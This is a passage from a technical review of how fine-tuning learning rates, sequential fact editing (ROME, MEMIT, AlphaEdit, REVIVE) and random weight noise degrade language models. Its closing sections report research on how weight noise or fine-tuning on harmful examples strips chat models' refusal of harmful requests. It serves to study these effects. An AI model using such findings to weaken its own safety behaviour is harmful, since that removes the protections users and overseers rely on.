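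The schedule divides a base rate by the square root of the recent average loss, up to a maximum rate of 50. A loss of 4 gives half the rate that a loss of 1 gives. With this schedule, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% on the new facts and its average on the general tests didn't fall. Llama 3 8B reached 84.3% on the new facts and lost 1.2 points on the general tests. Under ordinary fine-tuning, it reached 83.3% and lost 9.0 points.

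The results are good evidence that the timing of large steps matters, but the bound may not be the full explanation. The bound applies to plain gradient descent, where a larger gradient produces a longer step. Prashant and colleagues trained with Adam, whose step length depends much less on the size of the gradient. They also don't know the value of C, so an experimenter can't use the bound to predict which rate will be safe.

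### More damage for the same amount of learning

Rofin and colleagues tested whether higher learning rates cause more forgetting only because the model learns the new data more thoroughly. They fine-tuned four models, each with about one billion parameters, on dialogues with a helpful assistant at several constant rates. They compared the models at equal training loss, when each had fitted the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates still scored lower on six multiple-choice tests of general ability.

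They also measured how far the main directions of the residual stream had rotated from those of the original model. Higher learning rates produced more rotation at the same training loss. To explain this, they calculated what a shorter version of individual training steps would have done. Rotation grew roughly in proportion to step length, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly, because a longer step goes further towards the minimum or past it. Training at a high rate therefore causes more rotation per unit of loss reduction.

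The parabola with λ = 50 shows how this can become a steep rise in damage. The last row of the table gives rotation per unit of loss removed, assuming that rotation is exactly proportional to the learning rate. The values are scaled so that the value for a very small rate is 1.

| Learning rate (not in millionths) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss removed by one step | 44% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 19% |
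| Rotation per unit of loss removed | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 20 |

The loss of ability barely changes at low learning rates and then rises steeply near the limit of 0.04, although rotation grows linearly. This toy calculation has only one weight and leaves out Adam, so it can't predict the learning rate at which the rise would occur in a real model. It shows that a gradual change inside the model can accompany a steep loss of ability. Grading with a pass mark can make the curve steeper still, especially for long written answers.

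### Gradual and sudden forgetting in a continuous measure

Pass marks can't explain every steep loss. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. The smallest model, Pythia 160M, forgot more at every increase in the learning rate:

| Rate | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
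|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting (nats per token) | 0.49 | 1.45 | 2.07 | 3.11 | 5.23 |

Forgetting grew about elevenfold as the learning rate increased a hundredfold, with no obvious break. By contrast, Pythia 12B, the largest model, forgot only 0.10 nats at a rate of 30 but 6.0 nats at 300, enough to multiply its perplexity by about 400. This is a collapse in a continuous measure. The target effect disappeared along with the older abilities, and at 300 the model was worse at Korean than before training.

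Han and colleagues also found that the kind of forgetting changed with the learning rate. At low rates, much of it came from the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores. English words that never appear in the Korean text are always wrong answers there, so every training step lowers their scores a little. The gradients are tiny but nearly always point the same way, and Adam turns them into full-sized steps by dividing them by their own small size.

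The remedy is to raise Adam's constant ε for this one matrix. Adam adds ε to the number it divides by, so a larger ε shortens the steps of weights with very small gradients. The next table gives the share of forgetting that this change removed at each learning rate.

| Rate | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 51% | 51% | 44% | 15% | 9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 58% | 52% | 45% | 33% | 7% |
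| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 75% | 70% | 68% | 61% | 31% |
| Pythia 12B | – | 65% | 45% | 3% | 2% |

(At a rate of 10, Pythia 12B forgot too little for a meaningful percentage.)

The remedy works about equally well across the lower learning rates, even as forgetting increases, but loses most of its effect at higher rates. This drop suggests that most of the damage at higher rates has other causes, which repairing one matrix can't prevent. The rate at which the drop occurs depends on the model. At a rate of 300, the remedy still removed 61% of the forgetting in the small Qwen model but almost none in Pythia 12B.

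### Why longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. More pretraining normally makes a model better, but in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues found that it can also make the model worse after fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. A version with more pretraining scores higher than an earlier version before fine-tuning, but loses so much during fine-tuning that it then scores lower.

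Rofin and colleagues think the main cause is the falling learning rate during pretraining, rather than the amount of text alone. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end. If sharpness follows 2/η, where η is the learning rate, lowering the rate allows sharpness to rise, and a sharper model is easier to damage in fine-tuning.

Calculating the sharpness of a large model directly would take too much computing, so they instead added a small amount of random noise to the weights and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. In a model with 14 million parameters, small enough to calculate sharpness directly, this measure closely tracked the true sharpness.

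By this measure, sharpness rose during the pretraining of all five models examined. The most informative were Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose rapidly when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning at a high learning rate jumped at the same point, as did the rotation of the residual stream.

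Rofin and colleagues tested the explanation directly by pretraining SmolLM3 for another 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. They expected sharpness to rise only in the second run, but it fell slightly in both. They suggest that the run was too short, or that the different training text affected the result. The timing in SmolLM3 is still striking, but the claim that lowering the rate causes the fragility remains unproven.

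Whatever the cause, a learning rate that was safe for fine-tuning one version of a model may be too high for a later version, even if the two have the same size and design.

### How much the length of training matters

Much of the general damage happens early. Rofin and colleagues found that the residual stream rotated fastest during the first steps. When they used a second set of training data, general ability fell quickly at the start and then stayed almost level. Joshi and colleagues also saw severe forgetting begin early, and concluded that fewer passes through the data wouldn't have prevented it. A third pass at low learning rates improved the chemistry score a little and caused hardly any further forgetting, but two passes at higher rates improved the score more.

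Han and colleagues provide a rough comparison of learning rate and training length. Forgetting in Pythia 410M was 0.08 nats after training on 40 million tokens of code at a rate of 30, and 0.32 nats at a rate of 100. At the higher rate, ten times as much training brought forgetting to 1.27 nats. Forgetting therefore increased about fourfold when the rate slightly more than tripled, and about fourfold again when training was ten times as long. These figures are approximate because the runs come from separate sets of experiments.

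Forgetting can also level off. In Pythia 6.9B it grew from 0.24 nats after 40 million tokens of Korean to 0.31 after 80 million, and was still 0.31 after 160 million. The learning rate was falling during the run, which may partly explain this.

### A habit that disappears within a few hundred steps

Some behaviours are much more sensitive to the length of training than general ability is. Reasoning models write out their working between special markers before they answer, but most fine-tuning data contains only answers. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studied the effect of training these models on such data.

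One study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,674 chemistry questions with short explained answers, at a rate of 10. Each answer began with an empty reasoning section, following the model's default format. Before training, the model wrote a complete reasoning section for 73% of the chemistry test questions. This fell to about 10% by step 400 and zero by step 700, in both runs. Accuracy on the chemistry questions rose from 29% to 54% over the full 2,000 steps, so someone who measured only accuracy would have judged the run successful and missed the loss of reasoning.

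The loss also spread to other subjects. On school mathematics, the share of answers with complete reasoning fell from 98% to 60%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 80%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it was still right 98% of the time, so it seems to have lost the habit more than the ability. But it may have kept reasoning mainly on the easier questions.

This collapse differs from the forgetting in the learning-rate sweeps because the model learned it directly from the training data, where every example had an empty reasoning section. When Twist and colleagues left that section out of the loss, so that the model was not trained to reproduce it, 81% of chemistry answers still had complete reasoning at the end of training. However, accuracy on chemistry was lower, at 43%.

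The probability of skipping the reasoning may have risen more steadily than these figures suggest, because the choice depends on a few tokens at the start of the answer and the researchers always took the most likely token.

Other models lost their reasoning more slowly or in a different way. In Olmo 3 7B, the share of responses to the chemistry questions with complete reasoning fell from 84% to 59% over the whole run, mostly because the text broke off before the reasoning ended. On school mathematics, that share fell from almost 100% to 45%, and accuracy fell from 96% to 41%.

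Twist and colleagues also tried rates of 5 and 20, with one run for each model. At lower rates, the models generally kept reasoning for longer but learned less chemistry. In Qwen3-8B, however, reasoning on chemistry questions collapsed quickly at all three rates. A lower rate can therefore delay this kind of collapse, but it may not prevent it if the data keeps reinforcing the unwanted habit.

### A collapse that reverses

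A model can also recover from a collapse as training continues. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as home town, the two groups' answers came from separate lists. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came only from B's lists.

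Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered and later declined slowly. Since the training data contained nothing about group A, the facts must have survived the collapse.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a simpler network. All questions about home towns are worded alike, so their internal representations have a large part in common. Call the size of this common part c. When the network learns a new fact, it also moves its representations of similar questions. To a close approximation, every old fact's representation moves at the same velocity:

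velocity = −c × (average error gradient on the new facts)

At first, the new facts all shift the model towards B's list of answers, raising the score of every answer on that list, even for questions about people in group A. Suppose the right answer for someone in group A is "Boston", which scores 6, while the next-best answer on A's list scores 3 and the best answer on B's list scores 2. If the shift adds 5 to every answer on B's list, that last answer now scores 7, and the model wrongly gives it instead of Boston. Boston is still 3 points ahead of the next-best answer on A's list, so the model retains the fact even though its answer doesn't show it.

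Normalisation later reverses the shift. It fixes the length of each representation, so a large common part leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one person from another. This does no harm while the model is still guessing, but once it has learned the new people individually, it needs the distinguishing part, and further training shrinks the common one. The facts about group A then become readable again. The slow decline at the end comes instead from the accumulation of small changes specific to each fact.

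Subtracting the average change in scores from the transformer's output eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. Adjusting the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps to the lowest point by a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was always nearly the same. The collapse is therefore better plotted against progress on the new task than against the number of steps. An experimenter who stops training early out of caution may stop near the worst point.

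Recall of old facts does not always recover in a real language model. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on two kinds of new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. Palit and colleagues think the common shift stays useful in the second case because the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer. But the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

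Most of the facts that didn't return were still stored in the model. When the researchers removed the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The repair also erased some of the new learning, but the repaired model still recalled more old facts than an unrepaired one with the same accuracy on the new facts.

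Han and colleagues tried a similar repair on a model trained on Korean, but it failed. Undoing the shared drift in the scores of words missing from the new text reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Removing all of the drift left forgetting almost unchanged and damaged the model's Korean. They found that other changes made during training had come to compensate for the drift, so removing it didn't restore the original model. A collapse in recall is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost its knowledge, but whether anyone can recover it depends on what the model was learning and which weights changed.

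## Editing facts: the size and number of edits

The dose in factual editing is both how much each edit changes the weights and how many edits the model receives. Early experiments suggested that models tolerate a few hundred edits and then collapse without warning. A mistake in the editing software caused much of that pattern. With newer methods, the remaining collapse happens only after thousands of edits or does not appear in the range tested.

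### How ROME changes one fact

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes every token separately. Its first part turns the residual stream into a long vector of activations, and a matrix W then turns that vector into the output that the MLP adds to the stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the input vector and represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. The value Wk is the output vector and represents the information stored about that subject, such as its city.

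"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" looked for where to edit by scrambling the model's representation of a subject so that it no longer completed factual sentences correctly, then restoring one internal vector at a time. In the middle layers, restoring the MLP's output at the last token of the subject's name did much to bring back the right answer. The paper's method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes an MLP weight matrix, W, in one middle layer.

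Suppose the new "fact" is that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME calculates the subject's key k\* as an average over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, so that the edit works in different contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The last step is to replace W with

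Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W currently returns. C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys k from a sample of Wikipedia text, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C captures which directions ordinary keys occupy, and its inverse reduces the change along them. The numerator is a column times a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, and the denominator is a single number. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator cancels.

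The same formula shows what happens to any other key k. Its value changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The ratio is 1 for k\* itself and should be close to zero for unrelated subjects. If it is 0.02 for another subject, one edit moves that subject's value by 2% of the intended change. A thousand edits of similar size, each in a random direction, would move it by about 63%, because the total of random steps grows with the square root of their number. So some gradual damage is likely even when every edit works as intended.

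### How MEMIT spreads the change over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to edit many facts at once. ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value. MEMIT instead minimises the total squared error over the new facts and the old ones, which gives the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between the target values and the current ones. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant that is typically 15,000. A larger constant protects the old outputs more and makes the edit weaker.

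MEMIT also spreads each change across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters). For each fact, it calculates what the residual stream should contain after layer 8. It edits layer 3 to make a sixth of the required change, runs the model again to measure what remains, and edits layer 4 to make a fifth of that. It continues this way through layer 8, which it edits to make all of the remaining change. If every edit produces its intended change, the six layers contribute equally.

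The tests used CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to which an unedited model is likely to assign low probability. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 of them into GPT-J in one batch, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and its text was almost as varied as before. ROME, which inserts one fact at a time, worked well for up to 10 edits but had begun to fail by 32. After 10,000 edits it scored 50.2%, close to chance.

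### Slow decline and sudden failure

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL one fact at a time, using four random sequences of 1,000 CounterFact statements. As the edits accumulated, they tested the models on earlier edits and on four ordinary tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

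At first, ROME changed nearly every fact, while the models slowly lost earlier edits and became worse at ordinary tasks. After about 100 edits in one sequence and about 1,000 in another, the models suddenly lost most of their earlier edits and scored zero on those tasks, and new edits soon stopped working. When GPT-J had to name the network that aired *The Tonight Show*, it wrote "CBS" dozens of times.

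The distance between the edited layer's weights and their original values rose slowly and then jumped at a single edit. Gupta and colleagues took each edit that had caused such a jump and applied it to a fresh model, which broke immediately. They called these disabling edits. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer by 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ and a normal edit by 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ (both distances divided by the number of neurons in the layer), a ratio of about 400.

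The number of edits was a misleading measure of dose. If one fact in every 500 disables the model when edited, 10% of random edit sequences will include such a fact within 53 edits, 50% within about 350 and 90% within about 1,150. Models with identical tolerance would then appear to collapse after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the order of the facts.

Fine-tuning the same layer on each new fact produced only a gradual decline, but the models lost earlier edits much faster than with ROME and retained only a handful at a time. Gupta and colleagues capped how far fine-tuning could move the weights, because without a cap the models degraded immediately. ROME had no such cap, so the cap, rather than fine-tuning itself, may have prevented a sudden collapse.

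When MEMIT edited one fact at a time, its sudden phase began later, after about 1,400 edits in GPT-J and 4,000 in GPT2-XL. The fact edited at the breaking point did not cause a collapse when it was edited first, so in this case the collapse did depend on the earlier edits. GPT2-XL had lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its collapse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that MEMIT avoids disabling edits because it uses several layers. Another possible reason is that MEMIT's formula never divides by a single number that can come close to zero.

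### A collapse caused by the code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the reason that some ROME updates were so large. They found nothing in the mathematics to explain it, but the published code differed from the formula. It used the averaged key k\* in some places and, in others, the plain key k° that the subject has in the original prompt with no text before it:

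Δ = (v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°)

The difference hardly matters when the two keys are similar, but if they are very different, the denominator can be close to zero and the whole update becomes huge. The edit still succeeds on the original prompt, because multiplying Δ by k° cancels the denominator as before. That explains how a disabling edit could pass a test of whether the fact had changed. The denominator doesn't cancel for the averaged key, so the same subject in the middle of a text gets a value that is far too large, as does any subject with a similar key.

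Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same mismatch. In GPT2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that broke the model, while the numerators differed by only a factor of two. In nearly all the harmful cases in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token can't draw on any earlier text, and in these models its internal vector is very different from those of later tokens. The averaged key doesn't have this problem because it is computed with text before the subject.

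Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models did not have this problem because their software adds a special start token before every text, so the subject is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed too.

The repair is to use one kind of key throughout. Gupta and colleagues tried both options in *Rebuilding ROME* and made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J:

| Percentage of cases after 5,000 edits | Original code | Averaged key | Plain key |
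|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than the old one | 62.4 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Same test with the question reworded | 59.1 | 96.2 | 94.1 |
| Neighbouring facts still correct | 52.1 | 59.5 | 52.6 |

Both versions removed the sudden collapse but not the gradual decline. With the averaged key, the score on neighbouring facts was 80.6% when each edit was made to a fresh model and 59.5% after 5,000 edits to the same model. Guessing would score 50%. Performance on ordinary tasks also declined over long sequences of edits, and the updates kept growing.

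In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the repaired version, which uses the averaged key, no longer broke the models, but it often failed to change the facts that used to cause the trouble. When the test prompts began with the subject, it successfully changed only 5% of these facts in GPT2-XL and 31% in GPT-J. Success rose to 100% in both models when random text was put before the prompts.

A collapse threshold can therefore come from a method's code rather than from the model. Using the original ROME to estimate how many edits GPT-J tolerates would have measured how often one line of code divides by almost zero. The model still mattered, because the same code was harmless when the input began with a start token, but its stored knowledge did not set the limit.

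### Why the remaining damage builds up

With the faulty code accounted for, the main suspected cause is growth in the edited matrices. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked this growth in Llama 3 8B over up to 10,000 edits. The size of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared weights) grew to more than ten times the original with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts each change to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. Every edit increased the size, while the matrices in the neighbouring layers did not change.

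This kind of growth can make a model collapse suddenly even if no single edit disables it. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) shows mathematically that the squared size of the matrix grows exponentially under a basic version of the ROME update. If it grew by 0.5% per edit, a made-up rate for illustration, it would be 1.6 times the original after 100 edits, 12 times after 500 and 147 times after 1,000. Most of the growth comes in the later edits, even though each edit adds the same percentage.

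Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derive upper limits on growth for different sequential editing methods. If a method ignores earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits, t. If it also protects the keys of earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to 1 + log t, which is only about 10 after 10,000 edits. These limits assume that the keys and the gaps stay within fixed bounds. They note that both can grow with the weights near collapse, so the exponential growth in the other analysis could still occur.

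Their own method has a limit that doesn't rise at all. After each edit, it reaches the matrix that a single batch of all the edits so far would have produced. Their formula simplifies to

new W = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

where k and v are the new key and value, λ is the weight given to edits, and A is a weighted running total of kkᵀ over the ordinary keys and all the edited ones. The term v − Wk allows for whatever earlier edits have already done to this key's value, so the method doesn't make the same correction twice. The exact match with batch editing requires the editor to calculate keys and values from a saved copy of the original model. It also holds only if edits to one layer don't alter the targets for the next, which isn't the case in standard MEMIT.

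### The directions that edits corrupt

The size of the matrix doesn't show which parts of it the edits have damaged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* by splitting matrices into singular components. Each component has an input direction, an output direction and a strength called a singular value. The component takes the amount of the incoming vector that lies along its input direction, multiplies it by the singular value and writes the result along its output direction. The components add up to the original matrix, and those with the largest singular values are called dominant.

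In Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the MLP matrices from only the strongest components, which together made up 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model kept about 62.6% of its original performance on four language tasks. That figure is hard to interpret because guessing can earn a fair score on tasks with two possible answers. In a clearer test, they added noise of equal total size to different groups of components. Performance fell sharply when the noise affected the strongest components (the first 20% of the total), but hardly changed when it affected the weakest 30%.

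They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Scores on the edited facts and on ordinary tasks were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the rotation caused the collapse. The overall similarity between the dominant parts of the original and edited matrices dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling, so it would have been too late as a warning.

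Their remedy, REVIVE, provides a more direct test. It takes the update that any editing method proposes, breaks it down by input and output direction, and deletes every part that reads from or writes to a dominant direction. By default, it protects the components that make up the first 10% of the total. The table shows Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits, made in rounds of 100. ZsRE, a second collection, consists of questions with true answers. Its test is stricter because the new answer must be the model's top prediction.

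| Percentage of edits that succeeded | Alone | With REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 62.3 | 95.6 |
| MEMIT, ZsRE | 0.1 | 83.5 |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 90.6 | 93.4 |

With REVIVE, the edited models kept an average of 86% of their original performance on ordinary tasks. Without it, performance fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. MEMIT with REVIVE still changed 92% of CounterFact facts successfully after 20,000 edits, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 90% before editing to 62% after 10,000 edits and 57% after 20,000.

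The amount of protection also has a dose-response curve. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share from 10% to 30%, the success rate after 10,000 edits fell from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the score on neighbouring facts rose from 62.2% to 71.9%.

These results support the spectral account, but they don't separate the effect of the updates' direction from the effect of their size. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the size of one matrix from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 with REVIVE. The model may have kept working with REVIVE because the dominant directions were intact, because the total change was far smaller, or both. Comparing REVIVE with MEMIT updates scaled down to the same total size, without protecting any direction, would help distinguish these explanations.

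### How many edits current methods survive

There is no single number, because the answer depends on the model, the method and how many facts each weight change contains.

| Study | Method and model | Facts per change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | MEMIT, GPT-J | 1 | Sudden failure after about 1,400 edits |
| Zhang and colleagues | MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 100 | Near zero on ordinary tasks after 3,000 |
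| Zhang and colleagues | AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 100 | Near zero on ordinary tasks after 8,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 1 | Sharp decline after 2,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Batch-equivalent MEMIT, Qwen3-8B | 1 | Still working after 10,000 |

AlphaEdit kept working for about four times as many edits when they were made in rounds of 100 as when they were made one at a time. But it went through fewer weight changes, because each round changes the weights only once, so 8,000 edits in rounds of 100 make 80 changes. A description of the dose is therefore incomplete unless it gives both the number of edits and the size of each round.

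The last row is the strongest result for edits made one at a time. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the success rate in Qwen3-8B fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, and accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. No edited matrix grew by more than about 25% over that period. But the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits, and it fell to 8.8% after 10,000. On ZsRE, that score was 38.2% after 1,000 edits and fell by only one point.

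Liu and colleagues also tested four methods that, like REVIVE, trim each update after another method has calculated it. These methods delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. Liu and colleagues didn't test REVIVE, and they made one edit at a time to a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits, so their result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues. But it leaves open whether a model edited with REVIVE would avoid collapse after 10,000 separate weight changes, since REVIVE's main tests made no more than 200 such changes.

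*UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over as many as two million edits, although, according to its limitations section, some evaluation of the edited models did not extend to that scale. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of every method it tested on Llama 3.1 8B eventually declined, at different points.

A method can also fail after far fewer edits on a different model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with mostly standard settings. MEMIT, in batches of 100, lowered a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on MMLU only from 62.8% to 60.5%, but left a Mistral model at 24.3%, no better than guessing. AlphaEdit left the Qwen model at 27.5%. In all these runs, every tested edit still counted as successful, and the results of the usual check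 on neighbouring facts were unremarkable.

Even the surviving Qwen model lost abilities that MMLU doesn't measure. Anand gave it one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each question, all about facts that no one had edited. Its accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 45% after the MEMIT edits. A separate test measured how well the model's confidence separated right choices from wrong ones. Random weight changes of matching size had almost no effect on this ability, but the MEMIT edits damaged it about as much as noise strong enough to reduce MMLU accuracy to 37%. An experimenter who checked only edit success and MMLU would have concluded that 1,000 edits were safely within the usable range.

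## Adding noise to a model's weights

Fine-tuning and editing move a model's weights some distance in a particular direction, so it is hard to tell how much of any damage comes from the distance alone. Random noise is a useful comparison because its direction is not chosen to produce any particular change. Researchers add a random direction to all the weights, scale it up, and test the model at each scale. Large models can withstand a good deal of noise before their performance collapses, but a far smaller change in a chosen direction can do as much harm.

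### The formula and its units

Let θ be the list of all d weights in a model. The experimenter draws a list δ of d random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then tests the model with the weights

θ + αδ

at increasing values of α. What a given α means depends on how the experimenter scales δ. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, rescaled the noise in each layer i to the length of that layer's weights:

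δ̂ᵢ = (δᵢ / ‖δᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

An α of 0.1 then changes every layer by 10% of its length, much like relative strength in steering. Chen and colleagues did not rescale δ, so their α is the standard deviation of the noise on every weight, whatever the weight's size. The two scales are therefore not interchangeable. If a typical weight were 0.02, an α of 0.003 on their scale would be 15% of it.

In the version without rescaling, the noise moves the model a total distance of about α√d. For seven billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so an α of 0.003 moves the model a distance of 251 even though each weight barely changes.

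A third option is to make the noise proportional to each weight. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) adds this noise to one layer at a time in a 13-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, varying the noise level and the share of units affected. It reports that the mildest settings lowered accuracy on a naming test by 5 to 10 percentage points, while the harshest left only 10% to 25% of answers correct.

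### Safety near the original weights

Peng and colleagues tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They gave each noisy model 80 harmful requests and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe. The models kept refusing near their original weights, but beyond a certain distance refusals disappeared almost as abruptly as in a step function. They called the region where the models kept refusing a "safety basin", and found a wider one in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters than in one with seven billion.

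Counting refusal phrases can't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense, and the models were completely broken by α = 0.5. However, classifying the answers with a second language model gave a similar curve, and Llama 2's text stayed fluent up to about α = 0.4. At α = −0.25 along one random direction, Llama 2 correctly solved a sum about a company's spending but complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25 along the same direction, it refused the request but failed to solve the sum. These are single examples, but they suggest that which ability fails first can depend on the direction.

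Accuracy on three subjects from the MMLU exam declined gradually, and Peng and colleagues concluded that only safety has a basin, or flat region. Chen and colleagues later found flat regions for other abilities too when they scored written answers instead of likelihoods.

### How wide the flat region is

Chen and colleagues added noise to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8B Mistral model. They tested school mathematics, coding, MMLU and refusal of harmful requests. Their plots scale each curve to its own best and worst scores, so they show at what noise level an ability fails but not how many points it loses.

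The Qwen model's raw safety score stayed at 100% up to α = 0.001, and its raw scores stayed at 84% in mathematics and 76% on MMLU up to 0.0015. Its coding score had already fallen by two points at 0.0015, well below the α at which it collapsed.

In the Llama and Qwen models, the flat region was about as wide for safety as for MMLU, but narrower for coding. In the Mistral model, it was much narrower for safety than for MMLU. A noise level that leaves MMLU unchanged may therefore still damage coding or safety. Three models that also read images showed a similar ordering, with the flat region widest for recognising text in images and narrower for complex reasoning and safety.

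The flat region also grows with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had no clear flat region, and the 32-billion model's region was nearly twice as wide in α as the 7-billion model's. Since the total distance is α√d, the 32-billion model tolerated roughly four times the distance that the 7-billion model did. Wider margins could explain this, as they could for easier tests.

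Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a way to define an edge for a continuous loss, which has no obvious one. Near the weights of Qwen2.5 3B, the loss curves upwards, close to a parabola. Further out the curve begins to level off, and they place the edge at the inflection point, where the second derivative is zero. They find this point by increasing the change to the weights until the loss stops rising smoothly, fitting a smooth curve to the measurements and solving for the zero. The edge is further away in directions with lower curvature. They used these edges to choose training data, so whether abilities fail there remains untested.

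### What the statistical bound covers

No one can test every direction in a space with seven billion dimensions, but a random sample can show what most directions are like. If 100 random directions all leave a score unchanged, the standard Clopper–Pearson bound gives 99% confidence that at least about 95% of all directions leave it unchanged, regardless of the number of dimensions.

Using this method, Chen and colleagues report 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety of Qwen2.5 7B unchanged at a scale of 0.01. They measured safety only on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The scale is doubtful because their description of the test covers α only up to 0.003, and elsewhere they give the size of the region as both 0.003 and 0.03. The result is good evidence that random directions resemble one another, but not that noise of 0.01 is harmless, since the model's coding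 score had already reached zero at 0.006.

The bound also applies only to directions drawn at random. The remaining 10% could include every direction that fine-tuning is likely to take.

### The same distance in other directions

To compare directions fairly, Chen and colleagues took the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones, rescaled it to the length of the random noise, and moved the model's weights in that direction. They also used gradients to search for the change of the same length that did the most damage.

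| Direction | What happened as the distance grew |
|---|---|
| Random | Abilities stayed flat, then collapsed |
| Towards an official fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B | Much like random |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions | Narrower flat region and a steeper fall |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | Safety fell quickly, other abilities much like random |
| Worst case | Every ability was lost at the smallest distance tested |

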